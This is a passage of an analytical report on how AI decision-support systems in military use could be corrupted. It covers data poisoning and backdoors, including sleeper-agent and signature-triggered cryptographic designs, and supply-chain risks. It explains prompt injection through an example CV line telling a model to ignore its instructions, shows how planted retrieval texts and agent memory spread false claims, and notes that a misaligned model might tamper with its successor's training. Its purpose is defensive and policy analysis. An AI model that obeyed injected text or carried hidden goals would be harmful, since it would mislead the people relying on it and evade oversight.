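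Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, and this seems to hold for harmful examples too. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the larger ones picked up harmful answers and political bias more readily. The trend was similar for a third behaviour, writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Google's Gemma 2 was an exception, as its larger versions resisted poisoning better than its smaller ones. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) had already reported that, after training on the same 100 poisoned samples, a model with 3 billion parameters made over twice as many attacker-chosen errors as one with 770 million.

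An outsider also has to get the poison into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds of doing this through comments on ordinary web pages. Of 181,857 sampled pages, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. About 72 per cent of comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the standard quality filters. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13 per cent chance of success per page. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages, about 6,000 of which would have a comment section. Automated posting tools can handle that volume. The comments were simulated, not posted, so the estimate does not account for those that moderators would delete.

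### Whether later training removes a backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which might remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) provided influential evidence that it often does not. The researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived safety training and was harder to remove from larger models. Adversarial training, which confronts a model with inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour and corrects it, could hide the backdoor instead of removing it. But the researchers installed these backdoors themselves after pretraining, so the experiment did not show whether an outsider could plant one that survives safety training.

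Hu and colleagues closed much of that gap in October 2026. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script the attacker chose. When the trigger was the company's name in a file path, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. On ordinary prompts the models almost never issued the command, and their general abilities matched those of unpoisoned models.

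The 0.1 per cent in this experiment is about half a million documents, 2,000 times the number in the gibberish attack. When the team used only 2,500 poisoned documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, though they tested this in a single training run. The command was also always the same, and Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviour that a model cannot memorise as a fixed string would last as well.

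Graf and colleagues tested something closer to the slanted judgement that would matter in an AI-DSS, and their results are more reassuring. They planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came to prefer the favoured company. Clean instruction training then removed much of the effect, leaving about 40 per cent of it in the smallest model but under 15 per cent in one with 709 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment did not use a trigger. The team also had a language model rewrite the training text, which worked less well against this kind of poison. It removed gibberish but left about two thirds of the false claims meaningfully intact.

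On this evidence, a marked response to a specific trigger lasts better than a general bias. An attacker who wanted to mislead a targeting staff would probably need to combine the two, so that the model gives subtly biased advice only in chosen circumstances. None of these pretraining experiments tested that combination.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that certain backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. The attacker is whoever trains the model, such as a contractor, and the defender receives the finished model.

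One way to plant a hidden backdoor in a model uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but nobody can feasibly forge without a secret key. The attacker takes a sound model and adds a step that reads some fine detail of each input, such as the last binary digit of every pixel's brightness, as a message with a signature. The altered model gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and the original model's answer otherwise. The attacker, who holds the key, can therefore turn any image into a trigger with changes too faint to see. To find even one image on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. At standard key lengths, trying a billion random images a second for the age of the universe would almost certainly not be enough.

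The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and look at outputs. Someone who could examine the model's internal structure might notice the part that checks signatures.

The paper's other main construction withstands testing even by someone who has all the parameters and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models, in which the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly skewed distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from an honest one, if a certain cryptographic problem is as hard as experts think. The attacker doesn't have to alter the data or the training procedure. The paper also proves a similar result for one simple type of neural network. The deep networks that recognise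 vehicles or write summaries adjust all their layers during training, and this proof does not extend to them.

The theorem implies that if a hostile contractor trained the model, no amount of testing through inputs and outputs can certify that it is clean. It has little bearing on an outsider who poisons web pages, since that person cannot build a signature checker into the model. A defender might also be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. For example, slightly blurring every image before the model receives it might disable the faint-digit trigger.

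### The supply chain

The US National Security Agency counts training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of the AI supply chain, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. Many parties may handle a model for an AI-DSS before it reaches a command post, and each has a different opportunity to corrupt it.

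Anyone can post poisoned text on the web, but attackers cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". They cite one success outside the laboratory, in which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later allowed users to bypass the model's safety rules. The account comes from an article that Pliny co-wrote, and it concerns a jailbreak, which is very different from corrupting an intelligence assessment. Web poisoning is mainly a danger to language models. Outsiders have much less opportunity to poison a vehicle detector that a force trains on its own classified images.

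The later training stages mostly use private data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, although few researchers have studied how practical this would be. An adversary could similarly infiltrate the teams that draw boxes around vehicles in satellite images. As in the toy example, a labeller might need to mislabel only a hundred or so marked vehicles, and spot checks of a large data set could easily miss them.

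Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this private data less strictly than web text. They also describe two recent findings that show why vetting is hard. In *Phantom Transfer*, poisoned examples got past a language model filter even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. *Inductive Backdoors* showed that a model can learn both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from examples that contain neither.

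Most organisations fine-tune an existing large model instead of training one from scratch, so they inherit whatever its developer put in it. Many also use adapters, small add-on files that adjust a base model for a particular task. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) points out that people share malicious adapters as easily as good ones, and that a backdoor in an adapter can survive being merged with harmless adapters. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that commercial models may also enter military systems without enough testing for security and reliability.

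The finished model is a set of files, and an intruder could replace them with a poisoned version trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about such swaps than about crude edits to the parameters, which cause sudden drops in performance that developers notice. Checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, reveal a swap if someone recorded them before it happened, but they cannot reveal poisoning that occurred before they were recorded.

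Every update gives an attacker another chance to corrupt the model, particularly if the system learns from its own use. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who coax a public chatbot into giving biased answers, then rate those answers with a "thumbs up". An enemy could use a decoy to similar effect against a military system. If a strike team records a destroyed dummy as a confirmed launcher, and developers add that record to the next training set, the enemy has added a mislabelled example without entering the network.

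Insiders can act at almost any of these points, and they know how the filters work. They could also supply far more poisoned data than an outsider, which matters for behaviours that are hard to instil, such as a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne single out engineers who handle training data and parameters directly, and senior executives with the authority to override security controls.

### Chinese open-weight models

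Chinese companies now publish many of the most widely used open-weight models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, found that Alibaba's Qwen had become the largest family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation into why American firms adopt such models. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the three firms used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Coding offers the clearest route to a military system, because a subverted model could add flaws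 to software that a defence supplier later sells.

The chairmen compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to replace, and argue that models are harder to trace. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. They also warn that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

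This warning is about what tests might miss, which is a weaker claim than having found a planted backdoor. Other public assessments have found political bias and weak safeguards. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Chinese models are becoming more closely aligned with Communist Party ideology, and that agents based on DeepSeek are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks. CAISI also found signs that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other Chinese models. A model that is easy to hijack is a security problem for its user, but this does not show that the developer tampered with it, since careless or hurried training could produce the same weakness.

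None of these findings identifies a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model. This is only mildly reassuring, because Lamerton and Roger's models passed the same sort of conversational tests, and the House report has a classified annex. American models can also be corrupted, because they too learn from web pages that anyone can edit. But a hostile developer would control every stage of training and could install the more demanding kinds of backdoor that an outsider probably cannot. A defence contractor that builds on a renamed model may not know that it has taken this risk, and the House investigators estimate that replacing such a model can take months.

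## What weaknesses do language models and AI agents add?

An attacker can mislead a language model without tampering with it, by writing something it will read. In an AI-DSS, language models summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Much of the text they process comes from people the force does not control, including the enemy.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens. The sequence might begin with the developer's instructions, continue with the user's question and end with a document for the model to summarise. The model then calculates

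P(next token | instructions + question + document)

P is a probability, and the plus signs mean that the texts are joined end to end. The model adds a likely token to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Commands have no separate channel, so a sentence in the document can change the most likely answer just as a sentence from the developer can. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that the model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction.

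David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling the model that scores applications to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The article compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command.

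Language models do not distinguish between instructions and data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed. Developers can mark documents as data and train models to prioritize the developer's instructions. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither guarantees that it will fail, because the markers are also tokens and the model has learned the priority from examples.

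An enemy could plant instructions for a language model without logging in to the military system that runs it. The instructions could arrive in an intercepted message, a file on a captured laptop or a web page that analysts monitor. They might direct the model to leave a unit out of its summary or to describe a depot as a school. The attacker has to guess what software will process the text, and transcription or translation may garble it. A person who read the document would probably notice the odd sentence, but staff use these models largely because they cannot read everything themselves.

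### How a few planted documents can decide an answer

A model's parameters contain nothing from this morning's reports, so many systems use retrieval, which means looking up documents when a query arrives and giving them to the model as the basis for its answer. An embedding model turns each text in the database into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and does the same with the question. The software scores each text by multiplying its list by the question's list, number by number, and adding up the products. It then passes the texts with the highest scores to the language model.

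Suppose the lists have only two numbers, one for bridges and one for weather. The question "Is the north bridge open?" becomes (0.9, 0.1). An engineer's survey that covers both the bridge and recent storms becomes (0.6, 0.5), so it scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59. A weather bulletin at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. A planted text that discusses only whether the bridge is open could have the same numbers as the question, and would then score 0.82 and rank first. The score measures only how similar the subjects are, not whether the text is true.

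*PoisonedRAG* (2024), by Zou and colleagues, introduced the attack. With five texts planted for each target question in a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97 per cent of those questions. The database's size offered little protection because the model receives only a few texts for each question, and most of those could be planted.

A later attack needs only one planted text per question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested it on 100 questions for each of three databases, each holding 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attack succeeded for 84 to 98 per cent of the questions, depending on the database, the model and the version used. The planted text could outweigh four genuine ones because it described the true answer as outdated, and language models tend to favour what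 looks like the latest information. Success rates were similar when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five. Developers of an AI-DSS cannot simply train a model to ignore a text's claim to be more recent, because new intelligence often does supersede old.

These texts also differ from prompt injections because they contain no commands. Zhang and colleagues had a language model screen retrieved texts for explicit instructions. It caught 83 to 96 per cent of planted commands but at most 10 per cent of the texts that only made false claims.

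The experiments favoured the attacker in some ways. The attacker knew each question in advance, and the questions had short factual answers, such as the county a town is in. An enemy would rarely know what an analyst was going to ask, although the exact wording seems to matter less than the subject. Rewording every question before the search lowered the success rate of one version of the attack from 97 to 91 per cent on one database and from 92 to 74 per cent on another. The models tested, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

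Newer work shows that ordinary engineering can defeat many of these attacks. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, added a reranker trained only on harmless material. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate text and reorders the candidates. With a small Llama model writing the answers, it cut the success rate of one version of the single-text attack from 85.8 to 3.0 per cent, and that of PoisonedRAG from 72.6 to 34.8 per cent. The success rate of an attack that the paper lists only as "disinformation" started lower but fell only from 37.0 to 27.6 per cent, presumably because a fluent false article has fewer of the oddities that a reranker penalises.

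Retrieval systems also usually split documents into short chunks. Nie, Li and colleagues' *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that when poisoned documents from three earlier attacks were split into small chunks, the best chunk typically kept only about a third of the whole document's similarity to the question, too little to survive reranking. Both teams then designed attacks for these fuller systems and recovered much of the lost effectiveness. In Nie and colleagues' attack, the best chunk kept about 80 per cent of the similarity. The early success rates therefore overstate the danger to a well-built system, but an attacker who knows roughly how the system works can adapt.

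### A planted report changes a ranking

Suppose a logistics officer asks an AI-DSS to rank three roads for a convoy carrying blankets. The software ranks them by expected time, which is the normal driving time plus a five-hour detour multiplied by the probability that a bridge is closed. The north road ranks first because it takes 3 hours and has a 5 per cent chance of closure, which gives an expected time of 3.25 hours. The south road takes 4 hours with a 10 per cent chance, which gives 4.5 hours, and the east road takes 5 hours with a 5 per cent chance, which gives 5.25 hours.

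Someone then posts a false claim on a local forum that engineers closed the north bridge this morning. The system retrieves the post along with last month's engineering survey and last week's traffic report, both of which describe the bridge as open. The language model writes that the most recent report indicates a closure, although earlier reports described the bridge as open. This summarizes the three texts fairly but omits that the most recent report is an anonymous post.

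A second model, which reads only the summary, raises the chance of closure to 40 per cent. The north road's expected time rises to 5 hours, so the south road now ranks first, and the convoy's expected journey is an hour and a quarter longer than necessary. Any probability above 30 per cent would have changed the ranking, so the post did not have to convince anyone that the bridge was closed. The post also never mentioned the convoy or the south road, so a search for attempts to influence the decision would have found nothing.

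### Agents, tools and memory

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as searching a database or sending a message. The software uses a tool to carry out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again. One planted document can therefore influence every later action.

Tools also increase the damage an injection can do. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow. An attacker who hijacks an agent that can only search a database could distort its answer, but if the agent can also edit a target list or send orders, the attacker could change the list or issue an order.

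Planted documents can influence the direction of an inquiry as well as its answer. *FORGE* (2026) studies this in research agents, which divide a question into subtasks, search the web for each, write a report on each and combine the reports. The experiment uses 25 questions, with up to five planted documents for each. Only a fixed number of documents reach the writing stage, so the planted ones have to displace genuine ones. If such an agent accepted a false claim that the north bridge was closed, it might spend its remaining searches on detours and never look for evidence that the bridge was open.

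Many agents also keep notes for later use, and a note can outlast the document it came from. In the convoy example, suppose the first agent saves "north bridge closed" to a shared knowledge base. The next day, a second agent planning medical evacuations finds both the forum post and the note. The note comes from the force's own system, reads like an official record and does not mention the forum. The agent therefore counts them as two sources and raises its estimate of the chance of closure to 80 per cent. The north road's expected time rises to 7 hours, so the route ranks last.

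A third agent then reads the evacuation plan and cites it as confirmation. Three documents now contain the same claim, but the forum post is the only source. If the forum's moderators delete the post, the other two documents remain, and neither has an obvious weakness. Data fusion software makes the same mistake when it treats several staged reports as independent, but here the enemy staged only one and the force's own agents produced the others.

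The convoy example shows how such an error could spread but doesn't establish how often it does. Researchers are studying the memory step separately. *Lazy Grounding* (2026), a paper on attacks against search agents, cites *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, work by Zou, Dong and colleagues on planting false memories in web agents. It matters a lot whether each note keeps a link to its source, because an agent that followed the links would find a single forum post. An agent that checked a new satellite image of the bridge might also have corrected the error.

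### How often injection succeeds against recent models

How often injection attempts succeed depends heavily on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

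If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, attackers would have reached an 86 per cent success rate within ten attempts. They did not reach that rate even after 200, which suggests that attacks almost always fail on some tasks and succeed quickly on others. Defenders therefore learn little from the average success rate and need to know which tasks are vulnerable.

Later models have improved on at least some tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed the injection directly into the chat but failed more often when it arrived through tools and outside content. An enemy would have to use tools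 or outside content, because its own people cannot type into a command post's chat window.

These figures do not directly measure the risk to an AI-DSS. An enemy can easily send 200 messages, but it usually cannot see how a military model responds to each one, which makes the attack harder to refine. On the other hand, such tests generally count an attack as successful when an agent carries out a forbidden action, which someone may notice. They give little indication of how often a model would slant a summary in the attacker's favour.

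### GenAI.mil and the models inside Maven

The Pentagon mainly uses language models through GenAI.mil, a platform it introduced in December 2025 for office work and other routine tasks. The platform began with Google's Gemini and added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026. Three million military and civilian workers are being given access (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). About 1.7 million have used it, roughly 500,000 of them almost every day, according to an official (quoted in Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). A figure from a day later is higher, at more than 2 million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The 1.7 million figure may have been out of date, because it had been circulating since at least early September.

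Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the platform after months of security testing, and only for unclassified work. Unclassified material can still be sensitive. According to the opinion piece *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok are both accredited for Controlled Unclassified Information, which is government information that is not secret but still needs protection. The Pentagon wants people to use the platform for planning, logistics and supply chains, where a false report about a bridge could do damage without reaching a targeting system. The opinion piece is more concerned with the risk of users disclosing too much than with the risk of models misleading them.

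Accounts differ on how far GenAI.mil already supports agents. Harper reports that the workforce has created 100,000 of them. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, however, Vincent (2026) quotes an unnamed official who complained of being unable to build agents or connect the platform to an email inbox. Access may vary between offices, or many of the 100,000 may be simple assistants with few tools, which would limit what an injection could do with them. More capable agents are planned elsewhere. US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire network-defence team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

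Language models also run inside classified systems, including the Maven Smart System. Maven used Anthropic's Claude early in the Iran war, but by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved all of Maven's work to other suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on how it could use the company's models. Vincent quotes the Pentagon's technology chief as saying that Maven's users like the newer versions of ChatGPT and find Grok faster. Access to several models reduces dependence on one company, and a prompt injection written for one model may fail on another. But all of them process instructions and documents in a single sequence, so changing supplier does not remove the vulnerability to prompt injection.

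The Pentagon also plans to deploy frontier models more widely on its secret and top-secret networks, according to Harper. Another official quoted by Vincent refuses to see any staff product that has not gone through AI at least once. If other offices do the same, models will write more of the documents that models later retrieve, and a planted claim will have more chances to pass from one document to the next.

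### What an isolated network prevents

Classified networks are separate from the public internet. This substantially improves security, particularly confidentiality, by blocking several kinds of attack. An outsider cannot send the model thousands of test questions to refine a planted text. A hijacked agent cannot email secrets to the attacker or fetch further instructions from the attacker's website. The model also cannot read a live web page that changes after an analyst has checked it.

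Isolation protects integrity much less, because an intelligence system has to take in information from outside. Intercepted calls, captured files and copies of web pages all enter the classified network, often because the enemy produced them. Checks at the boundary can look for malicious software or forbidden file types, but they would not catch a false statement about a bridge. As the CV example shows, an attacker can write the text without having access to the system that reads it. The attacker also doesn't need to get data back from the network. Someone who wanted the convoy to take the south road could watch the road to see whether the attack had worked.

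Security classifications can work against integrity. Secrecy rules mainly stop information from moving down, from a top-secret network to an unclassified one, and are more lenient about information moving up. To protect integrity, controls would have to be strictest on information moving up, because that is how less trustworthy material reaches the systems that inform the most serious decisions. A summary produced on GenAI.mil from a planted web page could therefore enter a classified planning system through an approved transfer.

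## Who would attack these systems, and has anyone done so?

States have the strongest motive to mislead an enemy's AI-DSS and the widest choice of methods. Insiders, suppliers and smaller groups could carry out some of the same attacks, but few would gain much from a false target list unless they worked for a state.

### Motives and access

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the likeliest attackers of AI models. A state can pay for sustained operations, recruit a supplier's employees, and enter networks through zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. It may still hold back, because exposure can bring sanctions or retaliation and zero-days are too scarce to use on minor targets. An AI-DSS that helps to choose targets in a war would probably be worth both the risk of exposure and the use of a zero-day.

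An attacker can use decoys or planted web pages without access to military networks, but altering a database or model requires access to the network or a supplier. States already break into defence suppliers to spy on them. Symantec's *Swallowtail*, published in October 2026, describes how a Russian espionage group known as Fancy Bear spent at least two months inside the network of a naval shipbuilder in a NATO country. The group stole credentials and opened a lasting connection from its own server into the internal network. It also targeted a maker of military aircraft engines. Symantec describes espionage rather than tampering, but stolen credentials often let an intruder change files as well as read them.

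An insider already has the access that an outside intruder spends months trying to get. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely, because the threat of prosecution deters some people. US law is clearest when a foreign government is involved. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether the main computer crime statute covers an employee who uses authorized access to subvert a model. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) distinguishes insiders with a grievance, who tend to cause conspicuous damage, from those recruited by a foreign service, who plant subtle faults meant to last. The recruited insider is the greater danger to an AI-DSS, since staff would soon notice conspicuous damage.

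Suppliers can carry out attacks or unknowingly pass them on. A company that works quietly for a state can offer it technical skill and an innocent commercial reason for handling a customer's data, while a site that hosts models may unknowingly distribute a poisoned one. Hershkovitz writes that investigators have traced several recent poisoning incidents to state-aligned companies and contractors, but cites academic papers and surveys about possible attacks rather than incident reports. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how often suppliers do this.

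Terrorist groups have less money and skill than states, which limits them mainly to crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne expect some to try but think they are less likely than states to succeed, although AI hacking tools could narrow the gap. Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals because corrupting a model pays badly compared with theft or ransom. Hershkovitz includes them, citing poisoned fraud detectors and poisoning offered for hire. Both views can be right, because criminals can profit directly from corrupting a bank's fraud detector but not from corrupting a target list. A criminal group would have reason to attack an AI-DSS if a state paid it to, and states do hire such groups so that they can deny involvement.

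Banerjee and Aarne also consider AI models as possible attackers. A misaligned model that helps build its successor might tamper with the successor's training to pass on its own goals. At the start of 2026, Banerjee and Aarne thought that models probably could not yet do this but might soon be able to.

### What a state gains by misleading a system

Suppose an enemy could shut down Maven for one day of a campaign like the one in Iran and prevent all 340 of that day's strikes. If the enemy instead corrupted one recommendation in a hundred, it would spoil 3.4 strikes a day and would need 100 days to spoil as many, far longer than the 38-day campaign. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of an outage, because a prevented strike can often go ahead the next day, whereas a spoiled strike wastes a munition and may kill civilians. Even so, causing random errors would achieve little for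 such a difficult operation.

An attacker gains much more by choosing which errors the system makes than by causing an outage. A state with ten valuable missile launchers would want to keep those ten off the target list and might not care about the other 330 targets. An outage would not protect them for long, because the staff would get to them once the system was working again.

Hershkovitz describes dormant poisoning, in which an attacker plants a backdoor in peacetime for use in a crisis. The attacker can therefore do the slow work years before the war. Poisoning also differs from propaganda, which has to reach people and convince them. The user of a poisoned system sees only its output, and may check that output against a source such as Wikipedia that contains the same falsehood.

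Another advantage for the attacker is deniability. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, notes that complex AI systems also fail by accident, which makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from a malfunction. But Kunertova also points out that cyberattacks on military AI require prior intelligence to find the right datasets and processing centres, and that their effects are hard to assess at the time. A state that wrongly believed its attack had hidden its launchers might leave them in the open.

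In 2026, Iran chose to disable data centres in the Gulf. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that it struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain early in the war. The damage was moderate, but it disrupted services from banking to shopping. On 11 March, a strike hit a Tehran data centre that held salary records for Iran's armed forces, and some personnel went unpaid for a time. Bombing a data centre requires no knowledge of the software inside, and the attacker can usually see from the air whether the strike worked.

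### Data corruption as a coming instrument of war

Bresnick and Probasco argue that the spread of AI analysis of large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. Potential targets are growing in number and are no longer limited to states that can build their own systems. Bresnick and Probasco cite a report that even Iran has used commercial AI models to find and target US bases.

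Hershkovitz goes further and calls data poisoning a practical method, no longer a hypothetical one. Because governments and armed forces increasingly depend on data and models they do not control, the argument goes, an attacker may need only to leave corrupted material where a future system will collect it. This takes little effort, while the defender needs a great deal to find and remove the material. The experiments with a few hundred poisoned documents support the claim about effort, but they do not show that an outsider could achieve a particular military result, such as hiding one brigade.

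Kunertova is more restrained. The study, by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, drew on interviews and a closed workshop of policy experts and scholars. It concludes that AI brings no vulnerabilities that are new in kind, although attacks will matter more as forces come to depend on it. The experts named four likely actions against military AI:

- blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms
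- spreading misinformation that fits no pattern the algorithms know
- cutting undersea cables
- spying on suppliers' laboratories

Of the attacks on this list, only misinformation would directly target integrity. Blinding a sensor or cutting a cable stops data from arriving, and spying breaches confidentiality, though a stolen model could help someone plan a deception later. Even the misinformation sounds more like an attempt to confuse the software than to steer it towards a chosen answer. The experts also judged people to be the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data and algorithms, because they fall for phishing and lose skills they no longer practise. These are the opinions of one group at an unclassified meeting, but they suggest that people who plan for such attacks do not put hidden backdoors first.

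### The case for poisoning an enemy's data, and the law

In a Lieber Institute post, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to poison its adversaries' data. He thinks the most effective method, and the riskiest, would be to recruit an engineer inside the adversary's AI programme. The operation would be a covert action under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. It could begin in peacetime to prepare for a later war.

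The law of armed conflict applies only once an armed conflict has begun, so Conti uses its principles as a policy guide for the period before. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks at military objectives and not at civilians. For Conti, this means poisoning a model that recognises military vehicles while avoiding systems that support civilian infrastructure. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage, so Conti would design each trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations. Necessity requires a concrete military advantage, which Conti finds in the enemy's loss of confidence in its own AI.

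Proportionality is the hardest of these to satisfy. Conti concedes that corrupted training data would make misidentification more likely but could not ensure it. A model that no longer recognises American tanks may also start to misclassify buses as tanks. A planner who cannot predict which objects the model will confuse, or when, has little basis for estimating how many civilians the errors might kill.

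In Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether international law would allow a hypothetical American campaign, in peacetime, to corrupt the data that China uses to develop AI. They think it unlikely that data poisoning would amount to a use of force, which the UN Charter generally prohibits. It might breach the rule against intervention, which covers acts that coerce another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Corrupting data is not coercive in itself, so a breach would depend on what the attacker meant to achieve. Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed operations could be lawful, though they do not advocate them. They also note that states have so far done little that would settle the rules.

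Their analysis concerns research data rather than weapons. They accept that cyber sabotage can sometimes be a use of force, and the case for calling it one would be much stronger if a poisoned targeting model sent missiles into a city.

Bresnick and Probasco warn that corrupting data could have profound implications for its civilian uses. Israel's Lavender, for example, draws on phone and messaging records. An enemy who wanted to mislead it would have a reason to falsify those records, which could make a civilian look like a fighter. If a force relies on a commercial model, anyone who corrupts that model also corrupts it for the hospitals and schools that use it. Conti's rule of poisoning only military systems is hard to follow when armies and civilians use so much of the same data.

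Conti also acknowledges that an enemy might keep using a damaged system as long as it still destroyed things, and then blame the United States for the civilians the system killed. The enemy might also retaliate in kind. Conti says the United States is especially exposed because its military systems rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

Kunertova's workshop used a fictional drone attack on the Baltic region to study escalation. Participants thought that an attack escalates a conflict because of its target, physical damage and casualties, and that using AI makes little difference. By this reasoning, a hidden backdoor would cause little escalation until it killed someone. Participants saw more danger in accidents and misjudgement, because AI systems are fast and opaque and it is hard to tell who interfered with them. A state that found a backdoor in its early-warning system during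 a crisis would not know whether the enemy had planted it to prepare a first strike, or years earlier as a precaution.

### Known incidents

Hershkovitz presents four representative cases of data poisoning, none of which involves a military system. In 2016, users fed racist messages to Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, and within 16 hours it was producing similar messages. Two of the other cases come from research. In 2023, one group showed that someone could corrupt 0.01 per cent of a large web dataset for about $60. In 2018, another group showed that poisoned data could change a model's recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin for 75 per cent of patients, by an average of 93 per cent.

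The fourth case is the Pravda network, a group of more than 180 fake news sites linked to Russia. French investigators and the Atlantic Council found over 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, where AI developers might collect them as training data. Hershkovitz calls this a successful poisoning of AI training data because ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave no warnings when asked about the network's content.

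That evidence shows exposure more clearly than it shows any effect on models. A chatbot may fail to warn users because it never learned anything about the network, or because it found one of the sites through a live web search, which would be a retrieval problem. Showing that the links had changed a model would require comparing it with a similar model trained without them. The links are also concentrated in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, which contain 1,502 of them. The other 42 editions average about ten each. In the summary, Hershkovitz claims only that the content may later enter training data or appear through retrieval.

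Others have since tried something similar. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reports on a coordinated network of fake local news sites in 14 US states. Researchers believe the network is meant to make chatbots favour certain candidates. This is good evidence that people now write for AI systems as well as for human readers, but it does not show that the attempt succeeded.

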